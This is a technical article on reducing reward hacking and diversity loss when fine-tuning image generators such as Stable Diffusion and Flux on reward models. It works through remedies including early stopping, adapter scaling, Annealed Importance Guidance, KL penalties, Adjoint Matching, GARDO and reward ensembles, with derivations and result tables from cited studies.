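Some teams choose a checkpoint by eye. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 for up to 400 updates. For the sample images from ReFL and DRaFT, they picked the highest-reward checkpoint that had not yet lost much of the images' content. Their own method, VGG-Flow, also uses the reward's gradient but adds a penalty for departing from the base model's velocity. The table shows results after all 400 updates, without early stopping. Diversity is the variance of DreamSim features over 16 images, times 100.

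| Training reward | Model | Reward | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic predictor | Untuned | 5.99 | 23.12 |
| | DRaFT | 9.54 | 7.78 |
| | ReFL | 10.00 | 5.59 |
| | VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 22.12 |
| HPSv2 | Untuned | 0.280 | 22.42 |
| | DRaFT | 0.376 | 15.05 |
| | ReFL | 0.387 | 14.08 |
| | VGG-Flow | 0.386 | 18.40 |

On HPSv2, ReFL and VGG-Flow reached nearly the same reward, but ReFL lost twice as much diversity. Liu and colleagues plotted reward against diversity for checkpoints saved every five updates, and VGG-Flow kept more diversity at the same reward. Stopping ReFL or DRaFT sooner would therefore recover some diversity, but less than VGG-Flow preserves at the same reward.

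Early stopping works only if training improves the model before damaging it, which doesn't always happen. Flux lost realism when ReFL had barely raised its HPSv2.1 score, and all six models that Yan and colleagues stopped early scored below the base model on HPSv2.

Papers from 2026 still recommend early stopping. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, training on GenEval and a preference score together delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but shortcuts could still take over if training ran long enough. The paper therefore calls early stopping "an important practical safeguard". *EasyTune* (2026), which trains human-motion generators on differentiable rewards, lists early stopping on a validation set among the standard remedies and includes it in its software.

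### Scaling the adapter

Adapter scaling takes the final checkpoint and multiplies everything the adapter learned by a number α′ between 0 and 1:

θ = θ_base + α′ θ_LoRA

At α′ = 0 this is the base model, and at α′ = 1 it is the fully tuned one. Clark and colleagues found that the images changed smoothly between the two as α′ increased. They suggest that users could adjust α′ as they now adjust guidance strength. Scaling doesn't slow generation, and the developer doesn't have to choose a value before release. The same arithmetic works for a generator trained without an adapter, with the difference between its tuned and original weights in place of θ_LoRA.

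Clark and colleagues compared adapter scaling with early stopping and with KL regularisation, which penalises the tuned model for departing from the base model's predictions. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV, using their large-scale settings of 10,000 updates with 16 images each. They then measured PickScore, which had not been used in training. Adapter scaling gave the best PickScore for a given HPSv2 score. Adapter scaling and early stopping each needed only one training run, whereas the KL penalty needed a separate run for each strength.

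This is decent but limited evidence for scaling. It comes from one old generator and one pair of rewards, PickScore and HPSv2, which are built on the same CLIP model. The test also doesn't show which remedy preserved the most variety. The KL penalty applied only to the last denoising step, so the test may understate what such a penalty can do.

Clark and colleagues trained their largest model on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, and multiplied its adapter by 0.75 "to reduce reward overfitting". They show unselected samples from this model beside the base model's. Comparing it with their overfitted single-reward models can't isolate the effect of the scaling, since the rewards differ too.

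### Is scaling the same as a weight penalty?

Jena and colleagues state in their Lemma 2 that, under mild assumptions, scaling down the adapter gives the same weights as training with a quadratic penalty for moving away from the base model.

Let f(θ) be the negative of the expected reward, so training tries to minimise f. Let θ\* = θ_base + θ_LoRA be the minimum that training finds. At a minimum the slope is zero, so near θ\* the function looks like a bowl:

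f(θ) ≈ f(θ\*) + (θ − θ\*)ᵀ H (θ − θ\*)

The matrix H, the Hessian, describes how strongly the bowl curves in each direction. (The usual factor of ½ is folded into H.) Now add a penalty for distance from the base model, with strength α and weighted by the same matrix:

f(θ) + α (θ − θ_base)ᵀ H (θ − θ_base)

The slope of this sum is zero when

H(θ − θ\*) + αH(θ − θ_base) = 0

This holds at θ = (θ\* + αθ_base) / (1 + α), which is the same as

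θ = θ_base + θ_LoRA / (1 + α)

So α′ = 1/(1 + α). A factor of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty strength of 1/3, and a factor of 0.5 to a strength of 1.

If the bowl shape holds all the way back to the base model, moving a quarter of the way back loses only (1/4)² = 1/16 of the reward gained in training. A scaling factor of 0.75 therefore keeps about 94% of the gain, and 0.5 keeps 75%. A developer can check this approximation by measuring the reward at several factors.

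The assumption that f is convex near θ\* adds little if θ\* is a minimum, because a function can't curve downwards at its own minimum. But θ\* may not be a minimum. DRaFT runs for a fixed number of updates, and weight decay keeps pulling the adapter towards zero, so training may well stop where the gradient of f isn't zero. An adapter can also make only low-rank changes to the weights, and the best of those needn't be a minimum among all possible changes.

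Convexity near θ\* is also not enough. The bowl has to extend to the base model, because the penalty measures distance from there. Consider a model with a single weight w, which is 0 in the base model, and let the reward be the bell curve exp(−(w − 3)²/2). Training moves w to the peak at 3, where f is convex, as the lemma requires. For a penalty strength of 1/3, the lemma predicts w = 2.25, but the true minimum of f plus the penalty is at about w = 0.15, 5% of the way to the peak. The prediction is wrong because the bell curve is nearly flat around the base model, which the lemma's bowl doesn't capture.

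Jena and colleagues call the penalty Tikhonov (L2) regularisation, but their proof weights it by H. An ordinary L2 penalty applies equally to every weight and would give a different answer. Suppose H is 9 along one direction in weight space and 1 along another. An ordinary penalty of strength 3 keeps 9/(9 + 3) = 75% of the change in the first direction and 1/(1 + 3) = 25% in the second, whereas scaling by 0.75 keeps 75% of both. The ordinary penalty therefore removes most of the changes that matter little to the reward, while scaling removes the same share of every change.

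Adapter scaling doesn't need the lemma to work, so it is still a reasonable remedy, but it can't separate good changes from bad ones. Chen and colleagues object that existing remedies reduce the size of reward hacking without changing the direction of optimisation. Their examples are KL penalties and reward ensembles, but the objection applies most literally to adapter scaling. If an adapter makes foxes both sharper and more orange, scaling it by 0.75 keeps roughly three quarters of each change.

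### Base model first, tuned model last

Scaling also weakens the adapter equally at every sampling step. Jena and colleagues think this is wasteful, because the early steps determine which picture the model will draw and the late steps fill in detail. A remedy for lost variety should therefore act mainly on the early steps.

The argument uses a data distribution with two clusters, centred on +1 and −1. Adding noise moves the clusters closer together and blurs them. When the noisy mixture keeps 90% of the original signal, the centres are about four standard deviations of the noise apart, so it is clear which cluster a point belongs to. At 10%, they are 0.2 standard deviations apart and almost indistinguishable. A sampler that starts from noise must therefore commit to a cluster while the noise is still high. In the simulation, points that continued from a high-noise state ended up in both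 clusters, while points that continued from a low-noise state moved only within one.

Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), their remedy, runs both models at every step and blends their predictions:

prediction = γ(t) · base + (1 − γ(t)) · tuned

Here t counts down from T, pure noise, to 0, the finished image. The weight γ is 1 at the start and 0 at the end, so the base model chooses the composition and the tuned model finishes the picture. The schedule is

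γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p

With p = 1, the base model's weight falls linearly. With p = 2, which Jena and colleagues used for their visual comparisons, it is still 0.75 halfway through, and the tuned model has the larger weight only in about the last 29% of the chain. A higher p keeps the base model's weight above one half for longer. The user can change p at generation time without retraining, but every step needs predictions from two models. Clark and colleagues had already noted that combining models in this way increases generation time in proportion to the number of models.

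Distillation, which trains a fast "student" generator to imitate a slow "teacher", also tends to reduce variety, and research on it supports the idea that variety is decided in the early steps. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a sampler that uses the base model for the first step or steps and the distilled model for the rest. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) tested a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Replacing only its first step with the teacher's steps raised diversity from 0.214 to 0.312, with gains on 98 of 100 prompts. That was 91% of the gain available from replacing more of the student's steps. Distilled models lose variety for a different reason than reward-tuned models do, so this result shows where in the chain variety is decided, but not that AIG repairs reward-tuned models.

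A finding from DRaFT seems to point the other way, because Clark and colleagues had to leave the adapter on for at least the last 10 to 20 of 50 steps to change the images much. Their experiment was in effect an early version of AIG with an abrupt switch, although they looked at how much the images improved, not how varied they were. They also tried using the adapter only for the first part of the chain and concluded that having it on early helps too.

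The two results are compatible. In a 50-step chain with evenly spaced steps, the p = 2 schedule gives the tuned model a total weight equal to about 17 full steps, which is within Clark's range. With p = 5, the most conservative schedule in the study, the total is about 8 steps, so its effects should be weaker. AIG gives up whatever the adapter contributes in the early steps, but some of that contribution is probably the composition that the reward scores highest, which is what makes the pictures alike.

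### The reward-diversity curves

Jena and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL separately on PickScore and on HPSv2. All runs used DRaFT with the gradient from the last step only, 50,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, and four hours on eight H100 GPUs. For each combination of model and reward, they varied the strength of three remedies (the KL penalty, adapter scaling and AIG) and plotted the training reward against diversity. They measured reward on images for PartiPrompts and the HPSv2 prompts, and diversity on images for their 40 complex prompts. An ideal remedy would match the reward of the fully tuned model and the diversity of the base model.

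On the models trained on PickScore, AIG came closest to that ideal on every diversity measure, for both generators. Adapter scaling nearly matched AIG on FID but had lower recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on SDXL. The spectral distance is the most informative about collapse, since FID and recall also penalise a change of style.

AIG's lead was smaller on the models trained on HPSv2. Scaling had tended to beat the KL penalty after PickScore training, but the KL penalty seemed to beat scaling after HPSv2 training. Clark and colleagues, who also trained on HPSv2, had found scaling better, but they measured whether images still scored well on a second preference model, while Jena and colleagues measured whether images still varied. Scaling may well be better than the KL penalty for keeping those scores high and worse for keeping images varied, so its overall rank is less settled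 than the DRaFT result suggests.

The results for prompt fidelity were similar. The fully tuned models had lower CLIP scores than their base models. AIG had higher CLIP scores than adapter scaling in all four combinations, except on photo prompts. Reward training had made the images more cartoonish, and AIG retained more of this style, which reduces fidelity when the prompt asks for a photograph.

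The user study compared AIG with DRaFT at full strength. For each vote, participants saw nine images from each model side by side, for one of the 40 prompts and one of the four combinations. They compared the two sets on diversity, quality and match to the prompt, and could answer "equal". The 36 participants clearly preferred AIG for both diversity and quality in all four combinations. AIG did no worse on prompt match.

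AIG almost certainly improves on an over-trained model. But full-strength DRaFT is a weak baseline, because anyone who cared about variety would modify it before release. Participants never compared AIG with a scaled adapter, which takes less compute, so the case that AIG is better than scaling depends on the automatic measures.

Jena and colleagues also acknowledge that, under AIG, if the base model settles the composition, the tuned model can only move to a good picture near the one already begun. This is fine for style, but if the base model starts drawing two cats where the prompt asks for three, a late correction would have to change the layout. In their tests, image quality improved greatly but prompt fidelity did not improve significantly.

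There seems to be no published test of AIG on Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or any other recent generator. Both models in the study date from 2023 or earlier.

### The opposite order

A similar technique does have results on Flux, but with the models in reverse order. *MixGRPO* (2025), a policy-gradient method, uses the tuned model for the first part of the chain and the original model for the rest. The table shows each score's gain over untuned Flux by the share of steps the tuned model runs.

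| Steps by the tuned model | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | +0.029 | +0.007 | +0.283 | +0.017 |
| 80% | +0.053 | +0.012 | +0.521 | +0.042 |
| 100% | +0.056 | +0.012 | +0.518 | +0.009 |

Using the trained model for only the first fifth of the chain gives half of the gain in HPSv2.1. The last fifth adds only 0.003 to HPSv2.1 and erases most of the gain in UnifiedReward. *MixGRPO* recommends using the trained model for the first 80% of the chain, partly because the images looked best at that setting. *V-GRPO* (2026) used the same setting to evaluate its own Flux models, also to protect against reward hacking.

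The table also shows the same problem as early stopping, since choosing by HPSv2.1 alone would have led to 100%. The first row raises a concern about AIG, because if half of the reward gain on Flux comes from the earliest steps, using the base model for those steps could reduce the reward more than it did on the older generators. However, policy-gradient training may spread its changes across the denoising steps differently from DRaFT.

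The two orders address different faults. AIG preserves the variety determined in the early steps but may keep the tuned model's gloss. Handing the last steps back to the base model removes some of that gloss and texture, but if the tuned model has collapsed to one composition, that composition is nearly finished when the base model takes over. The scores in the table don't measure how much variety is lost by using the tuned model for the early steps.

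## Does a penalty for leaving the original model help?

Unlike early stopping and adapter scaling, a KL penalty changes the training objective, so that always drawing the single best picture is no longer the optimum. Training now maximises

E_p[r(x)] − λ KL(p ‖ p_base)

where p is the tuned model's distribution over images for one prompt, p_base is the base model's, and

KL(p ‖ p_base) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p_base(x) )

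The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the tuned model concentrates on pictures the base model rarely draws. In the fox example, oil paintings make up 10% of the base model's pictures, so a model that draws only oil paintings has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. The number λ converts divergence into units of reward, and a larger λ means a stronger penalty.

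### The regularised optimum

The best distribution under this objective has an exact formula:

p\*(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = λ [log p\*(x) − log p_base(x) + log Z], and put that into the objective. The terms with p_base cancel and leave

λ log Z − λ KL(p ‖ p\*)

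Only the second part depends on p. A divergence is never negative, and this one is 0 only when p = p\*.

The table applies the formula to the four kinds of fox. The last column repeats the earlier assumption that people would rate the oil paintings only 4.5, although the reward model gives them 6.0.

| λ | Sketch | Watercolour | Photograph | Oil painting | Average reward | Average human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
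| Base model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5.24 | 5.09 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 5.25 | 5.09 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 5.35 | 5.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 5.71 | 4.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.994 | 6.00 | 4.51 |

At λ = 1, the base model scores 5.24 on the penalised objective, a model that draws only oil paintings scores 6.0 − 2.3 = 3.7, and the optimum scores 5.29. The optimum gives every kind of picture a nonzero probability at every λ, which is the penalty's main advantage over plain reward maximisation. At λ = 0.1, though, the three kinds other than oil paintings are so unlikely that the model would almost never draw them.

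The penalty doesn't distinguish mistaken high scores from deserved ones, so every optimum in the table produces more garish oil paintings than the base model does (last column). A stronger penalty makes the increase smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

### From distributions to noise predictions

Nobody can compute this divergence directly for an image generator, because that would require the probability of a finished image under both models. Jena and colleagues use a standard upper bound, the sum of the divergences at each denoising step.

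Each step is easy to handle if the sampler adds fresh noise. The next, slightly cleaner image then comes from a bell curve with mean μ and spread s. The sampler fixes s, so the tuned and base models differ only in the mean, and the divergence between two bell curves with equal spread is

‖μ_θ − μ_base‖² / (2s²)

Both models start the step from the same noisy image, and each mean is a fixed multiple of the predicted noise plus a term that the two models share. The shared term drops out of the difference, so the divergence at step t is a constant times ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_base(x_t, c)‖². Jena and colleagues replace the constants, which differ from step to step, with a single λ. The loss that training minimises becomes

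−r(x_0, c) + λ Σ_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_base(x_t, c)‖²

The trainer runs the frozen base model and the tuned model on the same noisy image, subtracts one prediction from the other and squares the difference.

The derivation fails for DDIM, which adds no fresh noise. With s = 0, the KL divergence at a step is infinite unless the two predictions agree exactly. Clark and colleagues used DDIM, and Jena and colleagues used it for Stable Diffusion 1.4. In those runs the squared difference is a sensible measure of how far the model has moved, but it isn't a KL divergence.

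### A penalty on the last step only

Jena and colleagues write the penalty as a sum over all steps, but they passed gradients through only the last one. Clark and colleagues computed the penalty only at the last step. In both studies, the penalty could therefore correct the weights only through that step.

Penalizing only the last step may leave the early choices of composition unconstrained. By then the picture is nearly finished, and the penalty compares how the tuned and base models would clean up that same picture. Suppose the tuned model's early steps always produce the same fox, in the same pose, under the same sunset. If its last step then removes the remaining noise just as the base model would, the penalty is zero, even though the model has lost all variety.

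That is an inference from how the penalty works, and neither study compares a last-step penalty with one on every step. One argument against it is that a last-step penalty should also hold back the early steps to some extent, because every step uses the same weights, and Clark and colleagues found that training through the last step alone changes the whole chain.

Jena and colleagues object to KL penalties for the same reason as to adapter scaling, that they restrain all steps alike. If the inference is right, though, the penalty in their own runs acted directly on only the late steps. Its mediocre trade-off between reward and diversity may therefore be due more to where they applied it than to a weakness of KL penalties in general.

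### Choosing λ

Developers have to set λ before training, and finding a good value takes a lot of computing. Jena and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 50 at 32 GPU-hours each, so the sweep took 256 GPU-hours for one generator and one reward.

The value of λ that worked for one generator didn't work for the other. SDXL produced high-quality images at λ = 10, and smaller values didn't visibly improve them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down during training at λ = 10 and did best at 0.1. The two generators have the same basic architecture and differ mainly in size and a few extra inputs.

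The formula for p\* gives no reason to expect this breakdown. In theory, λ sets the trade-off between reward and divergence, so it shouldn't depend on the size of the network, and a larger λ should keep the model closer to the base model. The breakdown must therefore come from the training process. Jena and colleagues attribute it to different training dynamics in the two architectures. With a penalty this simplified, developers have to tune λ by trial and error, like other training settings.

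### Adjoint Matching and the starting noise

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with the usual samplers, the optimum under a per-step penalty is not p\*, even if the penalty covers the whole chain and keeps the right constants.

The reason is the starting noise. The sum of per-step divergences compares two chains that begin from the same x_T. Fine-tuning changes the steps, but x_T still comes from the same bell curve as before. Training can therefore only reweight the pictures that are reachable from each starting noise, separately for each one:

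p(x_0 | x_T) ∝ p_base(x_0 | x_T) exp(r(x_0)/λ)

If one starting noise leads to much better pictures than another, p\* would give more weight to the pictures from the better one. The tuned model can't do that, because both starting noises still turn up equally often.

The fox example shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of all starting noises lead to sketches 60% of the time and watercolours 40%. The other half lead to sketches 20% of the time, watercolours 20%, photographs 40% and oil paintings 20%. Together, the two halves give the base model's usual mixture. The table shows the optimum for λ = 1 under three kinds of sampler.

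| Sampler | Sketch | Watercolour | Photograph | Oil painting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fresh noise | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Some fresh noise | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| So much fresh noise that x_T has no influence | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Without fresh noise, each starting noise x_T leads to exactly one picture, so there is nothing to reweight and the optimum is the base model. In the middle row, the first half of the starting noises can't produce a photograph or an oil painting, so there are too few of both. Photographs become rarer than in the base model, although they score above the base model's average. Only the last row matches p\*.

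Domingo-Enrich and colleagues therefore fine-tune with what they call a memoryless noise schedule. For a flow model that moves in a straight line from noise (t = 0) to image (t = 1), the strength of the fresh noise is

σ(t) = √( 2(1 − t)/t )

The noise level is 4.2 at t = 0.1, 1.4 at t = 0.5 and 0.47 at t = 0.9, and it grows without limit towards t = 0. The early steps add so much noise that the finished image is independent of the starting noise x_T. For diffusion models, this is the schedule of DDPM, the older random sampler that DDIM has largely replaced. After fine-tuning with this schedule, users can go back to a sampler that adds no fresh noise and still get p\*. No other fine-tuning schedule guarantees this within the family of samplers that the paper covers. The proof assumes that pretraining was perfect.

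Adjoint Matching is also a training algorithm that uses reward gradients. One update has three parts.

1. Generate images with the memoryless schedule and compute the reward's gradient at each finished image.
2. Carry the gradient backwards through the chain, using the derivatives of the base model and not those of the tuned one. Call the result at time t g_t.
3. At every step, train the tuned model's velocity towards the target v_base + (σ(t)²/2) g_t.

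The loss needs no separate penalty term because its target includes the base model's velocity. Using the base model's derivatives leaves out terms that average to zero at the optimum, so the update takes less compute and is probably less noisy.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on their own flow model, with ImageReward as the training reward. They multiplied the reward by a constant, which corresponds to 1/λ, so a larger multiplier means a weaker penalty. All methods had roughly the same training time. The table shows averages over 1,000 test prompts, sampled without fresh noise. Diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt.

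| Model | HPSv2 | PickScore | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 17.89 | 18.15 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT, gradient from the last step | 24.37 | 19.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT, gradient from 40 steps | 24.06 | 19.45 | 36.53 |
| Adjoint Matching, multiplier 1,000 | 23.29 | 19.57 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, multiplier 12,500 | 24.49 | 19.76 | 37.24 |

With the largest multiplier, Adjoint Matching scored as well as last-step DRaFT on HPSv2, a reward that neither was trained on, and kept clearly more diversity. It also gave a better trade-off than stopping last-step DRaFT training at different points.

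However, the third row weakens the case for the penalty. DRaFT through 40 steps has no penalty, yet its HPSv2 score and diversity are close to those in the last row. So some of last-step DRaFT's lost variety seems to come from taking the gradient only at the last step, rather than from the missing penalty. Adjoint Matching still did better on PickScore and on the match between image and prompt.

The multipliers also show how far these models are from the theorem's optimum, p\*. A multiplier of 1,000 means λ = 0.001. If the base model generates two pictures equally often and their ImageReward scores differ by 0.05, p\* would favour the higher-scoring one by a factor of e⁵⁰. A model at p\* would therefore have practically collapsed, yet the trained model kept 76% of the untuned model's diversity. Training evidently ended long before it reached p\*, which partly explains the remaining diversity.

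### Does the penalty only slow hacking down?

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* contains the most direct objection to KL penalties. The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium with reinforcement learning and saw recurring styles and colours under preference rewards, and missing or simplified backgrounds under verifiable ones. A KL penalty slowed reward growth, but at comparable rewards, images from the penalised and unpenalised runs showed "qualitatively similar hacking behavior". The team thinks the penalty mostly delays the hacking.

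In the fox example, stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment also gives practically the same mixture as running a penalised one to the end. Reward-weighted training without a penalty gave 0.07, 0.11, 0.16 and 0.66 after 20 rounds, and the penalised optimum for λ = 0.275 is 0.07, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.67.

This happens because reward-weighted training, in the ideal case, moves little further from the base model than its reward requires. The derivation above shows that no distribution with the same average reward as p\* has a smaller divergence from the base model. A penalty can therefore help at equal reward only if unpenalised training moves further from the base model than the reward requires.

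Training on direct reward gradients seems to move a model further from the original than policy-gradient training does. At almost the same HPSv2 score, Liu and colleagues' VGG-Flow kept more diversity than ReFL, which has no penalty. Adjoint Matching's advantage over last-step DRaFT also suggests that a penalty helps, though the reservation about DRaFT's 40-step version applies. The objection to a penalty comes from policy-gradient training, which may move the model less far for the same reward.

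The two findings also concern different failures, since the comparisons with ReFL and DRaFT measure variety and the objection is about shortcuts that the reward model scores too highly. A penalised model can preserve more variety at a given score and still pick up the garish style, because the reward is higher for that style at every λ.

### When the base model becomes a burden

*GARDO* raises a different objection, that a fixed reference model hinders learning. As the tuned model improves, it diverges further from the base model, and the penalty can outweigh the reward. The optimum, p\*, also keeps the base model's weaknesses. If two images have the same reward but the base model generates one a hundred times as often as the other, p\* does too.

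A counting experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium supports this. The team trained the model on prompts for one to nine objects and tested it on prompts for ten, which the base model almost never gets right.

| Training | Accuracy, 1 to 9 objects | Accuracy, 10 objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Penalty strength 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Penalty strength 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
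| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| *GARDO*'s method | 0.77 | 0.38 |

The method has three parts. The first applies the penalty only to suspicious images. For each image in a batch, the method calculates the share of the other images that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. The penalty applies to the roughly 10% of images with the highest values.

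The second part replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the divergence passes a threshold or a set number of steps has gone by. The third part rewards variety by multiplying an image's advantage by the image's distance to the most similar image in the group, but only if the image scores above the average for its prompt. This condition keeps the model from getting a bonus for images that are merely unusual.

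The next table shows 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, with HPSv3 as a score that played no part in training.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| *GARDO*'s method without the variety bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| *GARDO*'s full method | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

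(The two GRPO runs omit a normalisation step that tends to magnify tiny differences in reward.)

The ordinary penalty fully preserved HPSv3 and diversity, but the model achieved only 58% of the GenEval gain. This is consistent with the finding that a penalty only slows hacking, because the table compares runs after equal numbers of steps, not at equal GenEval scores. The full method achieved the whole gain but ended slightly below the untuned model on HPSv3. The ordinary penalty is still the better choice for someone who values overall image quality more than the rest of the GenEval gain.

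Replacing the reference between phases risks weakening the penalty. By the formula for p\*, if each phase of training reached its optimum, the first would end at p_base(x) exp(r(x)/λ) and the second, starting from there, would end at p_base(x) exp(2r(x)/λ). Ten phases at λ = 1 would then be equivalent to one phase at λ = 0.1, where 99.4% of the foxes are oil paintings. The method's protection would then depend on its other two parts.

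In a test with text accuracy as the reward, the damage was small. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, the text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03.

All these results come from policy-gradient training. Selective penalties and a moving reference should also work with direct reward gradients, because both change only the penalty term. The variety bonus would need a redesign, since it multiplies an advantage and direct-gradient methods don't compute one.

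### Staying near better images

Another way around a weak base model is to anchor the generator to better images instead. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 13,000 synthetic images, one per prompt, from Nano Banana Pro, a stronger generator made by Google. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell these images from Flux's, and trains Flux to make the discriminator fail. The gradient-based version, FAIL-PD, sends the discriminator's gradient back into Flux, as DRaFT does with a reward model's gradient.

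The discriminator keeps learning during training, which a reward model normally doesn't. If Flux starts producing a texture that the discriminator wrongly scores highly, images with that texture become new negative examples. Ma and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a reward model with the same architecture to score the Nano Banana Pro images above the generator's own, and then freezing it. When they trained the generator on the frozen model's gradient, HPSv3 was 10.18 after 50 steps but fell to 8.90 after 400. With the discriminator that kept learning, HPSv3 was 10.82 after 400 steps.

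They also added the discriminator loss to the ordinary reward-gradient loss on HPSv3. In the table, UniGen-Bench and DPG-Bench measure how well images follow their prompts.

| Model | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flux, untuned | 51.84 | 76.74 | 8.71 | 3.2965 |
| Flux, ordinary fine-tuning on the 13,000 images | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 | 3.3063 |
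| HPSv3 reward gradient alone | 58.50 | 82.15 | 12.21 | 3.4254 |
| Discriminator alone (FAIL-PD) | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 | 3.3938 |
| Both | 60.88 | 84.49 | 12.94 | 3.4832 |

Ma and colleagues report that training on the reward gradient alone causes reward hacking, in which prompt fidelity "degrade[s] significantly". But fidelity was worse only in comparison with training on the discriminator alone. The reward gradient improved all four scores over untuned Flux and matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same images. The sample images are better evidence of hacking. Training on HPSv3 alone produced oversaturated pictures with unnatural fine texture, and adding the discriminator reduced both problems.

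The combined run is still impressive because it ended with a higher HPSv3 score than the run trained on HPSv3 alone, whereas an ordinary penalty usually lowers the reward somewhat. That happened in the policy-gradient version of the experiment, where adding the discriminator lowered HPSv3 from 12.56 to 11.75 and raised UniGen-Bench from 61.27 to 64.27.

That policy-gradient version also had an ordinary KL penalty against a reference model, and it still collapsed when training on the discriminator went past 450 steps. Ma and colleagues traced the instability to a few images with very large divergence, which dominated the updates even though the average divergence stayed under control. They fixed it by excluding from each update any image whose divergence was more than two standard deviations above the batch average. With this change, training ran for 800 steps without collapse.

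Ma and colleagues also write that the discriminator increases diversity when it accompanies a reward, but none of the four scores in their comparison measures diversity. The reference set has only one image for each prompt, so Flux can learn from it what a good image of a fox looks like, but not how much twenty images of a fox should differ.

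## Do several rewards together resist exploitation?

Many teams train against several frozen reward models at once, which is simpler than adding a discriminator that keeps learning. They hope that an image that exploits one reward model will score lower on the others. This works only if the reward models make different mistakes, and it also depends on how training combines their scores.

### Sums, minima and merged adapters

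Developers usually combine rewards with a weighted sum of the scores. A stricter method is to take the minimum, so an image's reward is its lowest score. Developers can also train a separate adapter on each reward and then use a weighted sum of the adapters.

In the fox example, people rate the oil paintings 4.5 but the reward model gives them 6.0. Suppose a second reward model agrees with people. The average score for oil paintings is then 5.25, below the 5.4 for photographs, so a generator that maximizes the average draws photographs. If the first reward model had given oil paintings 6.6, their average would be 5.55 and the generator would draw them instead. The minimum of the two scores is 4.5 in both cases, so a generator that maximizes the minimum draws photographs. If both reward models overrate oil paintings at 6.0, neither the average nor the minimum helps.

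When training on the minimum of several rewards, the gradient comes only from the lowest-scoring one, so the others have no influence on that update. The rewards also need a common scale. HPSv2 scores are around 0.3 and aesthetic scores around 6, so the minimum of the raw scores would always be the HPSv2 score.

Even when the members' mistakes are unrelated, a gradient can often raise all the scores at once. In the earlier linear example, a change of two brightness levels per pixel value raised the reward by 0.62. If the reward is instead the average of four linear rewards whose weights have the same size but unrelated signs, the best two-level change still raises each of the four by about 0.23. The ensemble removes almost two thirds of the gain, but training doesn't limit the size of the change, so it can recover the lost gain with a larger change.

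Real reward models are also related. If each score has an error of variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n scores has an error of variance

s² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.5, even averaging an unlimited number of members removes only half of the variance. PickScore and HPSv2 share a backbone, and the aesthetic predictor is also built on a CLIP network, so adding more scorers like these should give limited protection.

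### Weighted sums in practice

In their largest run, Clark and colleagues maximised 10 × PickScore + 2 × HPSv2 + 0.05 × the aesthetic score. The weights differ so much because the three gradients have very different sizes, not because some rewards matter more. The team tried a few settings and chose between them by the quality of the samples, so the ensemble already relied on human judgement. They still had to scale the adapter by 0.75.

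Ba and colleagues show that training on a sum of rewards can improve mainly one of them. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on reward gradients from ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS with equal weights, then compared its images with the base model's. The tuned model's image scored higher on HPS 83% of the time, but on each of the other three rewards only 47% to 52% of the time. Giving ICT and HP four times the weight of the other two lowered the HPS figure only to 80%.

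Averages can hide this, so Ba and colleagues also count the images that beat the base model's on all four rewards and those that lose on all four. In the table, PG-OT is their method. The last column gives the share of human comparisons that PG-OT won against each model, so a lower share is better for that model.

| Model | Better on all four | Worse on all four | PG-OT's win rate against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
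| Untuned | | | 76% |
| HP alone | 13.7% | 4.1% | 61% |
| HPS alone | 8.0% | 3.1% | 74% |
| Weighted sum (ICT 2, HP 3, CLIP 2, HPS 3) | 13.4% | 2.6% | 80% |
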